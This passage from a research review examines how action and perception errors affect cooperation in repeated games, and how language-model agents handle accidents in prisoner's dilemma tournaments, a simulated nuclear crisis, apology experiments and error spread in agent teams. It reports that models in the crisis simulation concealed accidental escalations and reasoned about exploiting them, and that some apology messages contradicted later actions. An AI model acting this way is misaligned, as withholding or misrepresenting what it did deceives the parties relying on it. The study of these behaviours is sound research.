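Each term makes one kind of defection unprofitable. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains *T* − *R* = 2 immediately, but with probability 1 − *g* its partner retaliates and the agent gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss from retaliation, 3(1 − *g*), is at least 2 only if *g* is at most one third. An agent that defects in every round averages 5*g* + (1 − *g*), which is at most 3 only if *g* is at most one half. The smaller limit applies, so *g* is one third.

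The formula assumes that errors are very rare and that the game is very likely to continue. Frequent errors make forgiveness more valuable, but they also weaken the link between a defection and its punishment, so an agent can safely offer less of it. At a 10% error rate, the highest level of generosity that still deters single defections falls to about 23%. Above an error rate of about 22%, even tit-for-tat without any generosity fails to deter them.

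### Contrition when agents disagree about what happened

Contrition works only if both agents agree about who defected first. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) trace what happens after a perception error in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. Suppose both agents cooperate, but A sees B's move as a defection. A defects in the next round and believes this is justified. B saw no provocation, so it punishes A, and A takes this as a second unprovoked defection. The two then take turns punishing each other, and each considers itself in good standing throughout. Their average payoff is 2.5, the same as in a tit-for-tat feud.

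An action error that the erring agent doesn't notice has the same effect. If intermediary software turns A's cooperation into a defection and doesn't report this to A, B's justified punishment looks unprovoked to A. A contrite software agent must therefore learn which action was executed, since it may differ from the one the agent selected.

A generous strategy doesn't have this weakness, because it forgives some defections regardless of their cause. Win-stay, lose-shift also recovers from a perception error. If player A mistakes player B's cooperation for defection, A defects alone in the next round, both defect in the round after that, and then both cooperate again.

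### Performance against other strategies

A strategy that does well against copies of itself may do badly against others. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three remedies using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulations, in which successful strategies become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against strategies that had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better against strategies that had adapted to them, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

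Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against an agent that always defects. It cooperates every second round, so it averages 0.5 points per round while the defector averages 3, the same as the defector would earn if both agents always cooperated.

These rankings depend on which strategies compete. Robert Axelrod's tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, and *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes a program that runs all 63 rules from the second tournament with an adjustable amount of noise. People wrote those rules for a game without errors, so they are good examples of opponents that haven't adapted to errors. The blog post *A new preprint* (2025) summarises a much larger tournament in which the best performer from Axelrod's second tournament finished only 16th. The post recommends generosity when there is noise and readiness to retaliate in short matches, which is consistent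 with the slow decline of tit-for-tat at low error rates.

### Errors and evolutionary stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Tit-for-tat fails this test when agents make no errors. Agents that always cooperate also earn 3 per round in a tit-for-tat population, because the two strategies differ only in how they respond to defection, and nobody defects. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Errors can break the tie by creating the off-path situations in which the two strategies act differently, just as Selten's trembles expose an empty threat.

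*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that agents' mistakes can stabilise both unconditional defection and a cooperative strategy, a modified version of tit-for-tat.

Boerlijst and colleagues describe how to check stability for strategies that depend only on the last round. For each situation that an error could produce, the analyst checks whether an agent would gain by departing from the strategy. Let *w* be the probability that another round follows. Against a contrite partner, a deliberate defection followed by contrition earns 5 and then 0, while cooperation earns 3 in both rounds. Cooperation is better if 3 + 3*w* > 5, so *w* must exceed two thirds. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the defector earns 5 and then 1, so stability requires 3 + 3*w* > 5 + *w*. No probability below 1 satisfies this, so win-stay, lose-shift is not stable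 with these payoffs.

A variant of win-stay, lose-shift called prudent Pavlov follows a mistake with two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. It is stable when *w* exceeds about 0.62, and it recovers from both action errors and perception errors. But each mistake reduces the pair's total payoff by 9, compared with 5 under ordinary win-stay, lose-shift.

A strategy's stability doesn't determine whether a population will reach it. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with only defectors, with an error rate of 0.1% and occasional new strategies. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 5.5, 79 of 100 populations ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. When the payoff was 3.5, 71 did. The simulations included only action errors, a condition that favours contrite strategies.

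Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1990) were more optimistic than Boyd, showing that evolutionary stability predicts cooperation when errors are vanishingly rare and strategies have limited complexity. A few newcomers in a population of defectors can use an unusual move to recognise one another and then cooperate. They lose something by making this move against a defector, but the loss is negligible if the game is long enough. If the game may end soon, the loss matters and defection can remain stable.

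*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that trembles can stabilise some conditionally cooperative strategies, but only if the benefits of cooperation are neither too low nor too high.

### How people respond to errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle action errors in an experiment with 384 participants. After each round, a pair continued with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, or about one error per person per game. Participants knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

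Cooperating reduced a participant's own payoff by 2 points and gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount. With the lowest multiplier, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With the higher multipliers, cooperative equilibria existed, and people cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. The researchers also varied the error rate with the highest multiplier.

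| Error rate per action | Cooperation over all rounds | Cooperation after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were thus much slower to punish when a defection might have been an error. To see why this was sensible, suppose 77% of partners mean to cooperate in every round and 23% mean to defect, roughly the split between cooperative and uncooperative strategies at the highest ratio. If a partner cooperates once and then defects once, the two observations cancel out, and the probability that it means to cooperate is still 77%. Without errors, a partner that defects after cooperating must have meant to defect.

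Lenient strategies also earned high payoffs. At the highest ratio and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, had an expected payoff of 29.7 points per game against the mix of strategies participants used. Tit-for-tat would have earned 29.0 and always defecting 21.0, yet an estimated 23% of participants always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for these participants to learn that they would earn more by cooperating. At the lowest ratio, however, always defecting earned the most.

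Errors can make a lenient strategy an equilibrium. One such strategy defects forever after two consecutive rounds that contain a defection. If there are no errors, an agent can defect once against it and go unpunished, but when errors are possible, a deliberate defection is risky because an accidental one in the next round would end cooperation. At the highest ratio, the strategy is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not for an error rate of zero.

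Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had reported evidence of the strategy in 1996, based on how rarely participants in their experiment cooperated right after defecting against a cooperating partner. Fudenberg and colleagues doubt that interpretation, because those participants also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, and win-stay, lose-shift always cooperates then. FORRT's entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the Fudenberg experiment, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

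### Deliberate defections disguised as errors

Some participants reported that they cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partner would mistake the defections for errors. An agent that forgives accidents gives its partner a reason to disguise deliberate defections as accidents. Against tit-for-two-tats, an agent that alternates between defection and cooperation is never punished. If neither agent slips, the alternating agent averages 4 points per round and its forgiving partner averages 1.5.

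Counting defections over a longer period limits this kind of exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, because any allowance large enough to protect honest partners leaves room for some cheating. Suppose honest partners err in 1% of their actions, and an agent accepts up to three defections in 100 rounds. Over each 100 rounds, the agent would have about a 2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest partner and about a 74% chance of catching a partner that defects 5% of the time. But a partner that errs 1% of the time could add two deliberate defections every 100 rounds, gain about 4 points, and stay within the limit roughly three times out of four.

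Better observation can ease this trade-off. If both agents could see a trusted log of the actions each selected, they could play tit-for-tat based on those selections and ignore the errors. At a 10% error rate, each would average the full 2.89. Partial observation also helps. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of identifying a deliberate defection, after which the defector must cooperate for several rounds while its partner defects. Each round of punishment reduces the defector's payoff by 3, so four rounds give an expected punishment of 2.4, more than the 2 gained by defecting. Longer punishments also make a false accusation more damaging.

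Information about how a partner has treated others is a weaker safeguard. Heller and Mohlin (2015) studied agents that meet at random and see limited information about each partner's past behaviour. Whether cooperation is stable depends on the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, but defection is stable at every level of observability and noise. A record of past behaviour can therefore support existing cooperation without being enough to establish it.

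An apology helps only if the agent making it gives up enough payoff. A message that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate defection, since an agent that defected on purpose would send it too. Contrition works as an apology because the agent that defected accepts a payoff of 0 instead of 3 in the next round, and this loss of 3 is larger than the 2 it gained by defecting. The other agent therefore doesn't need to determine whether the defection was deliberate.

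Compensation can achieve the same deterrence with less waste, if agents can transfer something of value such as money or computing time. After A defects alone, A has 5 and B has 0. If A then transfers 3 to B, B has what it would have received from mutual cooperation and has no reason to retaliate. A keeps 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating, so it has no incentive to defect deliberately. The pair loses only 1 point from the mistake, and at a 10% error rate two equally reliable agents again average 2.89. Because each error reduces A's own payoff by 1, A also has a reason to make fewer.

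This arrangement needs a credible threat to punish agents that refuse to pay compensation, and protection against partners that falsely report defections to collect it. A trusted record of executed actions would settle such claims. Ignoring genuine errors would instead require a record of the action each agent selected, which is usually harder to provide.

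## Language models in games where actions go wrong

A person who programs an agent for a repeated game can choose generosity or contrition as its rule, but a language model's response to a defection depends on its training and prompt. Researchers therefore have to test whether the model allows for accidents.

### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned them all into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, both without errors and with a 10% chance that each action would flip to its opposite.

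Under the default prompt, which describes the game directly, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points per round against one another without errors and 2.62 with them. Claude's fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Two agents that always intend to cooperate average 2.89 at this error rate, so the errors themselves account for only about 0.1 of each drop, and the rest is reaction loss. GPT-4o's strategies lost 0.27 points to it, about as much as a pair playing win-stay, lose-shift. Claude's lost 0.82 and ended up below 2.25, the average for two tit-for-tat agents and for two agents choosing at random.

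An average of 2.07 implies long stretches of mutual defection, because agents that take turns defecting in a tit-for-tat feud still average 2.5. A pair that always intended either mutual cooperation or mutual defection would have to intend defection in about half of the rounds to average 2.07. However, the figure covers many pairs of strategies, and some may have recovered from every error while others never did.

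Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. This may explain part of the difference, although they didn't test it. An accidental defection against a cooperator puts the erring agent five points ahead. A strategy that reacts to falling behind will then retaliate, even if its partner has already returned to cooperation.

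Claude did much better when the prompt described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game. Its cooperative strategies then averaged 2.51 with errors. Willis and colleagues suggest that a real-world setting makes the model more likely to treat a hostile act as a possible accident. A third type of prompt, which asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy, left Claude's average with errors at 2.05.

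### Why errors helped aggressive strategies

Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 agents, four of each attitude, to see which attitudes would spread under competition. For each match, an agent drew a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude. After all the agents had played one another, the simulation copied one of them, favouring those with high payoffs, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This repeated until every agent had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, aggressive agents would take over in one third of the populations.

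Each entry in the table gives the result without errors and then with them. The last column rests on 100 simulated populations per condition.

| Model and prompt | Payoff of cooperative agents against each other | Payoff of aggressive agents against cooperative ones | Populations that became all aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00, 2.62 | 2.09, 2.17 | 14%, 16% |
| GPT-4o, realistic situation | 2.82, 2.74 | 2.29, 2.53 | 13%, 23% |
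| GPT-4o, rewritten | 2.99, 2.61 | 2.57, 2.47 | 19%, 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99, 2.07 | 1.42, 1.45 | 4%, 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, realistic situation | 2.64, 2.51 | 2.24, 2.42 | 14%, 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewritten | 2.86, 2.05 | 2.18, 2.02 | 16%, 37% |

In every row, aggressive agents took over more often when there were errors, though the smallest increases could be chance. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because when a defection might be an accident, there is less reason to retaliate, and an agent that defects only occasionally can go unpunished.

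If this were the main reason, aggressive agents should earn clearly more against cooperative ones when errors are possible. They did so only with the prompts that described a realistic situation. Even there, part of the gain may not come from disguise, since errors also raise the average payoff from 1 to 1.29 when both agents intend to defect.

A more general cause is that cooperative agents earned less from one another in every row. Claude's rewritten strategies show this best. Errors reduced what aggressive agents earned against cooperative ones, yet aggressive agents took over more than twice as often, because the cooperative agents' payoff had fallen almost to the same level. With payoffs this close, the outcome was largely luck, and the 37% takeover rate is within sampling error of the one third expected from chance alone. Errors had mostly removed the reward for cooperating, and strategies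 that restore cooperation quickly should bring that reward back.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 simulated populations per condition. The table lists the share of populations that became entirely aggressive under the default, realistic and rewriting prompts, in that order. The last column shows how much less often cooperative agents took over when there were errors, averaged over the three prompts.

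| Model | All aggressive, without errors | All aggressive, with 10% errors | Fall in cooperative outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2%, 5%, 23% | 24%, 28%, 29% | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2%, 24%, 21% | 20%, 40%, 36% | 15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14%, 19%, 27% | 31%, 36%, 32% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2%, 12%, 4% | 14%, 31%, 25% | 15 points |

Aggressive outcomes became more common in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. Changes in cooperative outcomes varied widely around the averages, from a fall of 28 points for GPT-5.4 Mini's rewritten strategies to a rise of 1 point for those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

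With action errors, most of the figures are again close to one third or below it. The same pattern appears in populations that began with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, where aggression would win two thirds of the time by chance alone. Aggressive agents took over in 12% to 65% of these populations without errors and in 52% to 77% with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the clearest sign of a real advantage for aggression. Under the realistic prompt, its aggressive agents won more often than chance from both starting points, at 40% against a chance level of one third and 77% against two thirds.

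With errors, cooperative outcomes fell by an average of 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that the difference of about 7 points has a standard error of about 7.8, largely because the original experiment simulated so few populations. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, so it is weak evidence that newer Claude models cope better with errors. The average fall grew from 6 points for GPT-4o to 15 points for GPT-5.4 Mini.

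The comparison also depends on the measure. Cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically in most of these games, so it matters little which of the two takes over. The rise in aggressive outcomes is more informative, and by that measure the newer Claude model did worse, averaging 17 points to the older one's roughly 12.

Each combination of model and prompt has only a single library of 75 strategies, which adds uncertainty that simulating more populations doesn't remove. Suppose that a fifth of the cooperative strategies a model tends to write never forgive a defection. A batch of 25 would contain five of them on average but could easily contain three or seven, and all 500 populations would draw on the same batch. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore limits the conclusions to the libraries tested. The models also wrote separate "noise-aware" strategies for the games with errors, so the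 comparison combines the effect of the errors with the effect of telling a model to expect them.

Turning strategies into programs adds further uncertainty. In this experiment, each provider's own model wrote the programs, so a coding mistake could be mistaken for a strategic choice. For *Not a Monolith* (2026), a follow-up with four Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini write all the programs. In games without errors, cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 when a different model wrote the programs as a check.

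### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

In these tournaments, a program written by a language model responds to each error, and the model itself takes no part in the game. In Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, the models themselves responded to events as they happened. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The options formed a 30-rung ladder from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

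Any action from the first nuclear threats upwards could go wrong, with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15% depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. An accident moved the action one to three rungs up the ladder. Only the side that made the error was told about it, and its opponent saw just the escalated action. These are action errors in the strict sense. Unlike the random flips in the prisoner's dilemma, they happened only when tension was high and never made an action milder.

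Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and on 46 turns, about one in seven of the total. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompt invited models to consider doing so. Some models reasoned that staying silent could help them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to exploit a similar reputation. Claude saw a risk that its accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

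In Payne's examples, opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. Yet the models' inference was often reasonable. Above the lower rungs, Claude went beyond its announced action 60% to 70% of the time. If an agent does this deliberately in 60% of its turns and accidents affect 15% of the others, accidents add another 6% of turns, so only about one in eleven of its unannounced escalations is an accident. GPT-5.2 clearly exceeded its announcements in only about 10% of turns, so its opponents had more reason to suspect an accident.

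The models' silence is also weak evidence about how they would behave in cooperative settings. The two sides were competing for territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss, so admitting an accident could give away an advantage. The opponent would also have had little reason to believe an admission, since a player could just as easily claim that a deliberate move was an accident. Agents working on a shared project might be more open, because a misunderstanding would hurt them all.

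Models reached the top rung, strategic nuclear war, three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two cases. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one rung below the top. In the other, it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, three rungs below the top, which included several tactical nuclear strikes. The accidents escalated choices that were already extreme, but they did not start a nuclear crisis from calm conditions.

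An agent that wants to avoid the top rung, nuclear war, therefore has to allow for accidental escalation. Claude's highest action was a strategic nuclear threat, two rungs below the top, in 10 of its 14 games. Payne describes this as a deliberate ceiling, but an accident could still have carried Claude past it into nuclear war. If accidents affect 10% of actions and are equally likely to add one, two or three rungs, each such threat has about a 7% chance of becoming nuclear war. Over ten threats, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Under these rules, an agent can rule out accidental nuclear war only by staying at least four rungs below the top.

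Payne describes no games in which the accident rule was off, so the tournament cannot show how much accidents increased escalation overall. The three games without accidents are not a suitable comparison, because accidents could follow only from nuclear-level actions and short or restrained games were therefore less likely to have one. The two accidental nuclear wars are easier to interpret, because the records contain both the selected and the executed action. Without the accidents, GPT-5.2's actions on those turns would have been less severe.

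An analyst could still use the existing data to study how opponents react to accidents. Among nuclear-level actions with the same assessed risk, chance determined which ones went wrong. The analyst could therefore match turns by selected action and assessed risk, then compare the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move after an action that went as intended. Only 46 turns had accidents, and some of those ended a game, so this comparison would detect only large effects.

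### Apologies and compensation

An agent can also try to repair the damage by accepting a lower payoff, as contrite tit-for-tat does. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a small test of this with Gemini Pro. Two agents choose how much to produce, and each earns its own output multiplied by (15 − total output). Their combined earnings are highest when each produces 3.75 and earns 28.1.

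In round 6, the researchers' software made one agent produce 5.625, the most profitable way to exploit a partner that produces 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5. In round 7, the software made the first agent produce only 2.5, and its partner returned to 3.75. The low output resembled an act of contrition because it reduced the first agent's payoff by 6.25 compared with mutual cooperation, more than the 3.5 it could have gained by overproducing.

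Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a single run and don't report repeating it. In their sample prompt for a related game, they also tell agents to punish exploitation, so the agents may have retaliated because they were instructed to.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies, payments and later behaviour separately. Between August and October 2026, they tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, each paired with a copy of itself. They specified how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The data contain 8,640 records, including 480 from a second experiment in which agents could add compensation to an apology.

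In the first experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely at other times. Mistral also apologised almost every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Cooperation did not reliably follow an apology. After apologising for defecting against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%, but their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. In the same situation, Claude cooperated 73% of the time and its partner 76%, while Mistral cooperated 48% of the time and its partner 21%.

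A partner that defects once after an apology may still have accepted it, since a contrite tit-for-tat agent would also retaliate once before cooperating again. Ufeoshi and colleagues ended each trial after one further choice, so they could not observe whether the agents would have cooperated again a round later.

Some messages contradicted the actions that followed. Claude occasionally proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing option A, although option A meant defection. Claude may have misunderstood the labels, but a partner would find it hard to tell this from bad faith.

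In the second experiment, an apologising agent could take over some of its partner's penalty points. The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which one agent had defected against a cooperator, leaving penalties of 0 and 10.

| Model | Apologies with a payment | Average payment | Mutual cooperation after a payment | Mutual cooperation after an apology without payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
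| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no trials |

Gemini's results suggest that payment helps, since its partner always cooperated after a payment and usually defected without one. Claude's results suggest the opposite. The agents chose whether to pay, so the trials with payments may also have differed in other ways, such as the wording of the apology. Only an experiment that assigned payments at random could isolate their effect.

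In terms of the points described in the prompt, the payments were often large enough to discourage deliberate defection. In two of the three versions of the game, mutual cooperation gave each agent a penalty of 2, so defecting alone saved 2 points and any payment above 2 made it unprofitable. Fully compensating the partner would have taken a payment of 8. In the third version, mutual cooperation gave each agent a penalty of 5, so a payment of 5 cancelled the gain from defecting and fully compensated the partner. However, the payments did not affect any later payoff, so an agent gave up only the points described in its prompt.

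Ufeoshi and colleagues also did not present any of the defections as accidents. They chose each defection themselves but told the agent in its prompt that it had chosen to defect. The agent therefore had no reason to explain the defection as an error, and its partner had no reason to suspect one. The results concern repair after apparently deliberate defections, and don't show whether a model would disclose a real accident or whether its partner would believe it.

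Fudenberg and colleagues compared how people respond to a defection when errors are possible and when they are not. None of these experiments with language models makes the same comparison.

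## How errors spread through teams of language-model agents

When agents compete, the main danger of an action error is that another agent retaliates. Agents that share a goal have little reason to retaliate, but they often rely on one another's work without checking it. Suppose a purchasing team's research agent means to report a price of 10 but reports 100. An analyst agent builds a forecast on that price, and a third agent cancels an order because of the forecast. The analyst and the third agent make no action errors of their own, but their actions cause most of the loss.

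Most experiments on this problem deliberately give one agent a false statement and follow it through the team, so they measure what happens after an error but not how often agents make one.

### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false statement spreads in rounds. An agent has the error if it asserts the statement or relies on it. In each round, an agent with the error passes it with probability β to each error-free agent that reads its messages, and drops it with probability δ, for example because it checks a source. The message network specifies which agents read whose messages.

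If *s* is the probability that an agent has the error now, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the probabilities for the agents it reads, its probability in the next round is

(1 − δ)*s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)…].

The first term covers an agent that had the error and kept it, and the second covers an agent that adopts it. With β = 0.1, an agent that reads from two agents with the error has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of adopting it in that round.

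While few agents have the error, these chances nearly add up, and the error's prevalence is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ each round. ρ is the network's spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. It measures how quickly the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. The error becomes more common at first if βρ is greater than δ.

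In a team of five where every agent reads every other agent, each route can continue to any of four agents at each step, so ρ is 4. In a two-way hub, a route can go from the hub to any of four workers but must then return to the hub, so the number of routes multiplies by four every two steps and ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, every route ends after at most four steps, so ρ is 0. The table uses β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3.

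| Network of five agents | Spectral radius ρ | βρ | Early trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 4 | 0.4 | grows by 10% per round |
| Two-way hub | 2 | 0.2 | shrinks by 10% per round |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | no feedback, dies out |

The threshold shows whether the number of agents with the error will grow or shrink, but not by how much. In the model of the fully linked team, each agent's chance of having the error levels off at about 22%, which means 1.1 agents have it on average. If one agent starts with the error, the average number affected therefore barely grows.

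How the error spreads also depends on which agent has it first. If it starts in the hub, the expected number of agents with it rises from 1 to 0.7 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.1 in the first round before it declines. If it starts in a worker, the number falls to 0.8 in the first round.

The threshold can be badly misleading for a chain. An error never returns to an earlier agent, but it can still reach the last one, which writes the team's output. In a single pass through five agents, an error in the first reaches the last with probability β⁴. That probability is 0.01% at β = 0.1 but 72% at β = 0.92, the value Xie and colleagues estimated for a chain of language-model agents. They estimated δ at 0.005, so βρ was below δ, yet 92% of the agents had the planted text by the end.

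These estimates come from planting a random codeword and running each network 20 times for five rounds. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and the low δ is weak evidence about how well they correct real errors. The estimates of β ranged from 0.37 in the fully linked network to 0.92 in the chain, so an operator can't use β estimated in one network to predict what would happen after rewiring the team.

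In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in teams built with six common software frameworks. In five of them, every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth 89% did, even though some teams included a reviewer. In two teams organized around a central agent, an error introduced through that agent always reached every agent, while one introduced through a worker reached only 10% or 16% of agents.

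These rates probably overstate how often ordinary errors spread, because the researchers put the notice in an agent's system instructions, which models tend to treat as authoritative. When they inserted a false claim into an ordinary message without a supporting argument, it rarely reached the final product. The main exception was one framework on multi-step mathematics problems, where the rate was 47%.

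### Links that carry both corrections and errors

Earlier studies found that team structure affects how far errors spread. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, describe work by Shen and colleagues, who planted correct or incorrect outputs in one agent and measured how they affected the team's decision. Moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still passing on useful information. Another study, NetSafe, found that structure also affected how vulnerable teams were to attacks.

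Niu and colleagues ask when a network can have enough links for agents to correct one another but too few for errors to multiply. In their example, each of 32 agents alone is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. If the answers are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for that vote to be right 90% of the time.

Those links also carry errors. Suppose an agent with an error exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before correcting itself, and each exposure convinces the neighbour with probability *q*. With 16 neighbours, the error then spreads to 16 × 0.12 × *q* = 1.92*q* further agents on average. This is 0.64 if *q* is one third, so the error tends to die out, but 1.28 if *q* is two thirds, so it tends to multiply. In the second case, no network is both accurate enough and safe from spreading errors.

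This conflict depends on how communication scales with the number of links. If every neighbour reads every message, each new link adds exposure. If an agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, each new link weakens the others, and the error's initial growth rate doesn't depend on the number of links, though its eventual reach still can. In simulations with a fixed amount of communication and *q* at two thirds, an error spread to at least seven agents in 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the network.

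The researchers also tested six copies of Grok 4.3 on 36 invented yes-or-no style tasks, with an error planted in one copy. When each agent had two, four or five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours respectively adopted the error directly. This was one third of the exposed neighbours each time, so the error spread directly to more agents when there were more links. In 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the error reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours and 33% when each had four or five.

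A constant one third could arise in two ways. Each neighbour may have had an independent one-in-three chance of accepting the error, or all the copies may have accepted it on a third of the tasks and rejected it on the rest. In the second case, the copies' mistakes would have a common cause, and a majority vote among them would correct very little.

### What an amplification factor measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while central coordination limits this to 4.4. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and models from three companies. Independent agents don't communicate, and the system combines their results at the end. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigns work and checks results before combining them.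 Decentralised agents debate with one another, and hybrid teams use both central coordination and debate.

The amplification factors come from an analysis of the tokens in the execution traces, the written records of what the agents did. They are relative to a single agent, whose factor is 1. They are not ratios of failure rates, since a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and a team could not fail 17.2 times as often. The last column of the table shows each team's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

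| Structure | Trace-level amplification | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

By this measure, independent teams failed 18% more often than single agents, and the other teams did about equally well. Kim and colleagues also found that independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, while teams whose members checked one another made 22.7% fewer on average.

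The trace-level factor alone did not significantly predict success. Its interaction with single-agent performance on the task was significant at first, but not after correction for multiple tests. Each team structure also has the same factor value on all six benchmarks, so the factor can't explain why central coordination raised success by 81% in financial analysis but halved it in a planning game. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the game's strict sequence of steps. Teams and single agents had the same total token budget, so the tokens used for coordination left fewer for reasoning about each step.

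A simpler amplification factor is the team's probability of failure divided by each agent's probability of error. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) considers *n* agents that each complete one part of a task and err independently with probability *p*. If any error ruins the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *np*, so the amplification factor is at most *n*. If a checker catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*).

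With three agents and a 10% error rate per part, the team fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71 over one agent doing one part. A single agent that did all three parts with the same error rate would also fail 27.1% of the time, so this amplification comes from the number of parts, not the number of agents. A checker that catches half of the errors reduces the team's failure rate to 14.3%.

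Banu warns against combining the two sets of figures to conclude that central coordination catches 1 − 4.4/17.2 = 74% of errors, because the two factors measure different things. The main teams that Kim and colleagues tested had at most four agents, so a factor of 17.2 would exceed the limit of *n*.

The limits also assume that the agents' errors are independent. If all three agents always err together, the unchecked team fails only 10% of the time instead of 27.1%, but a checker prone to the same errors will catch fewer of them.

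### Lost and altered messages

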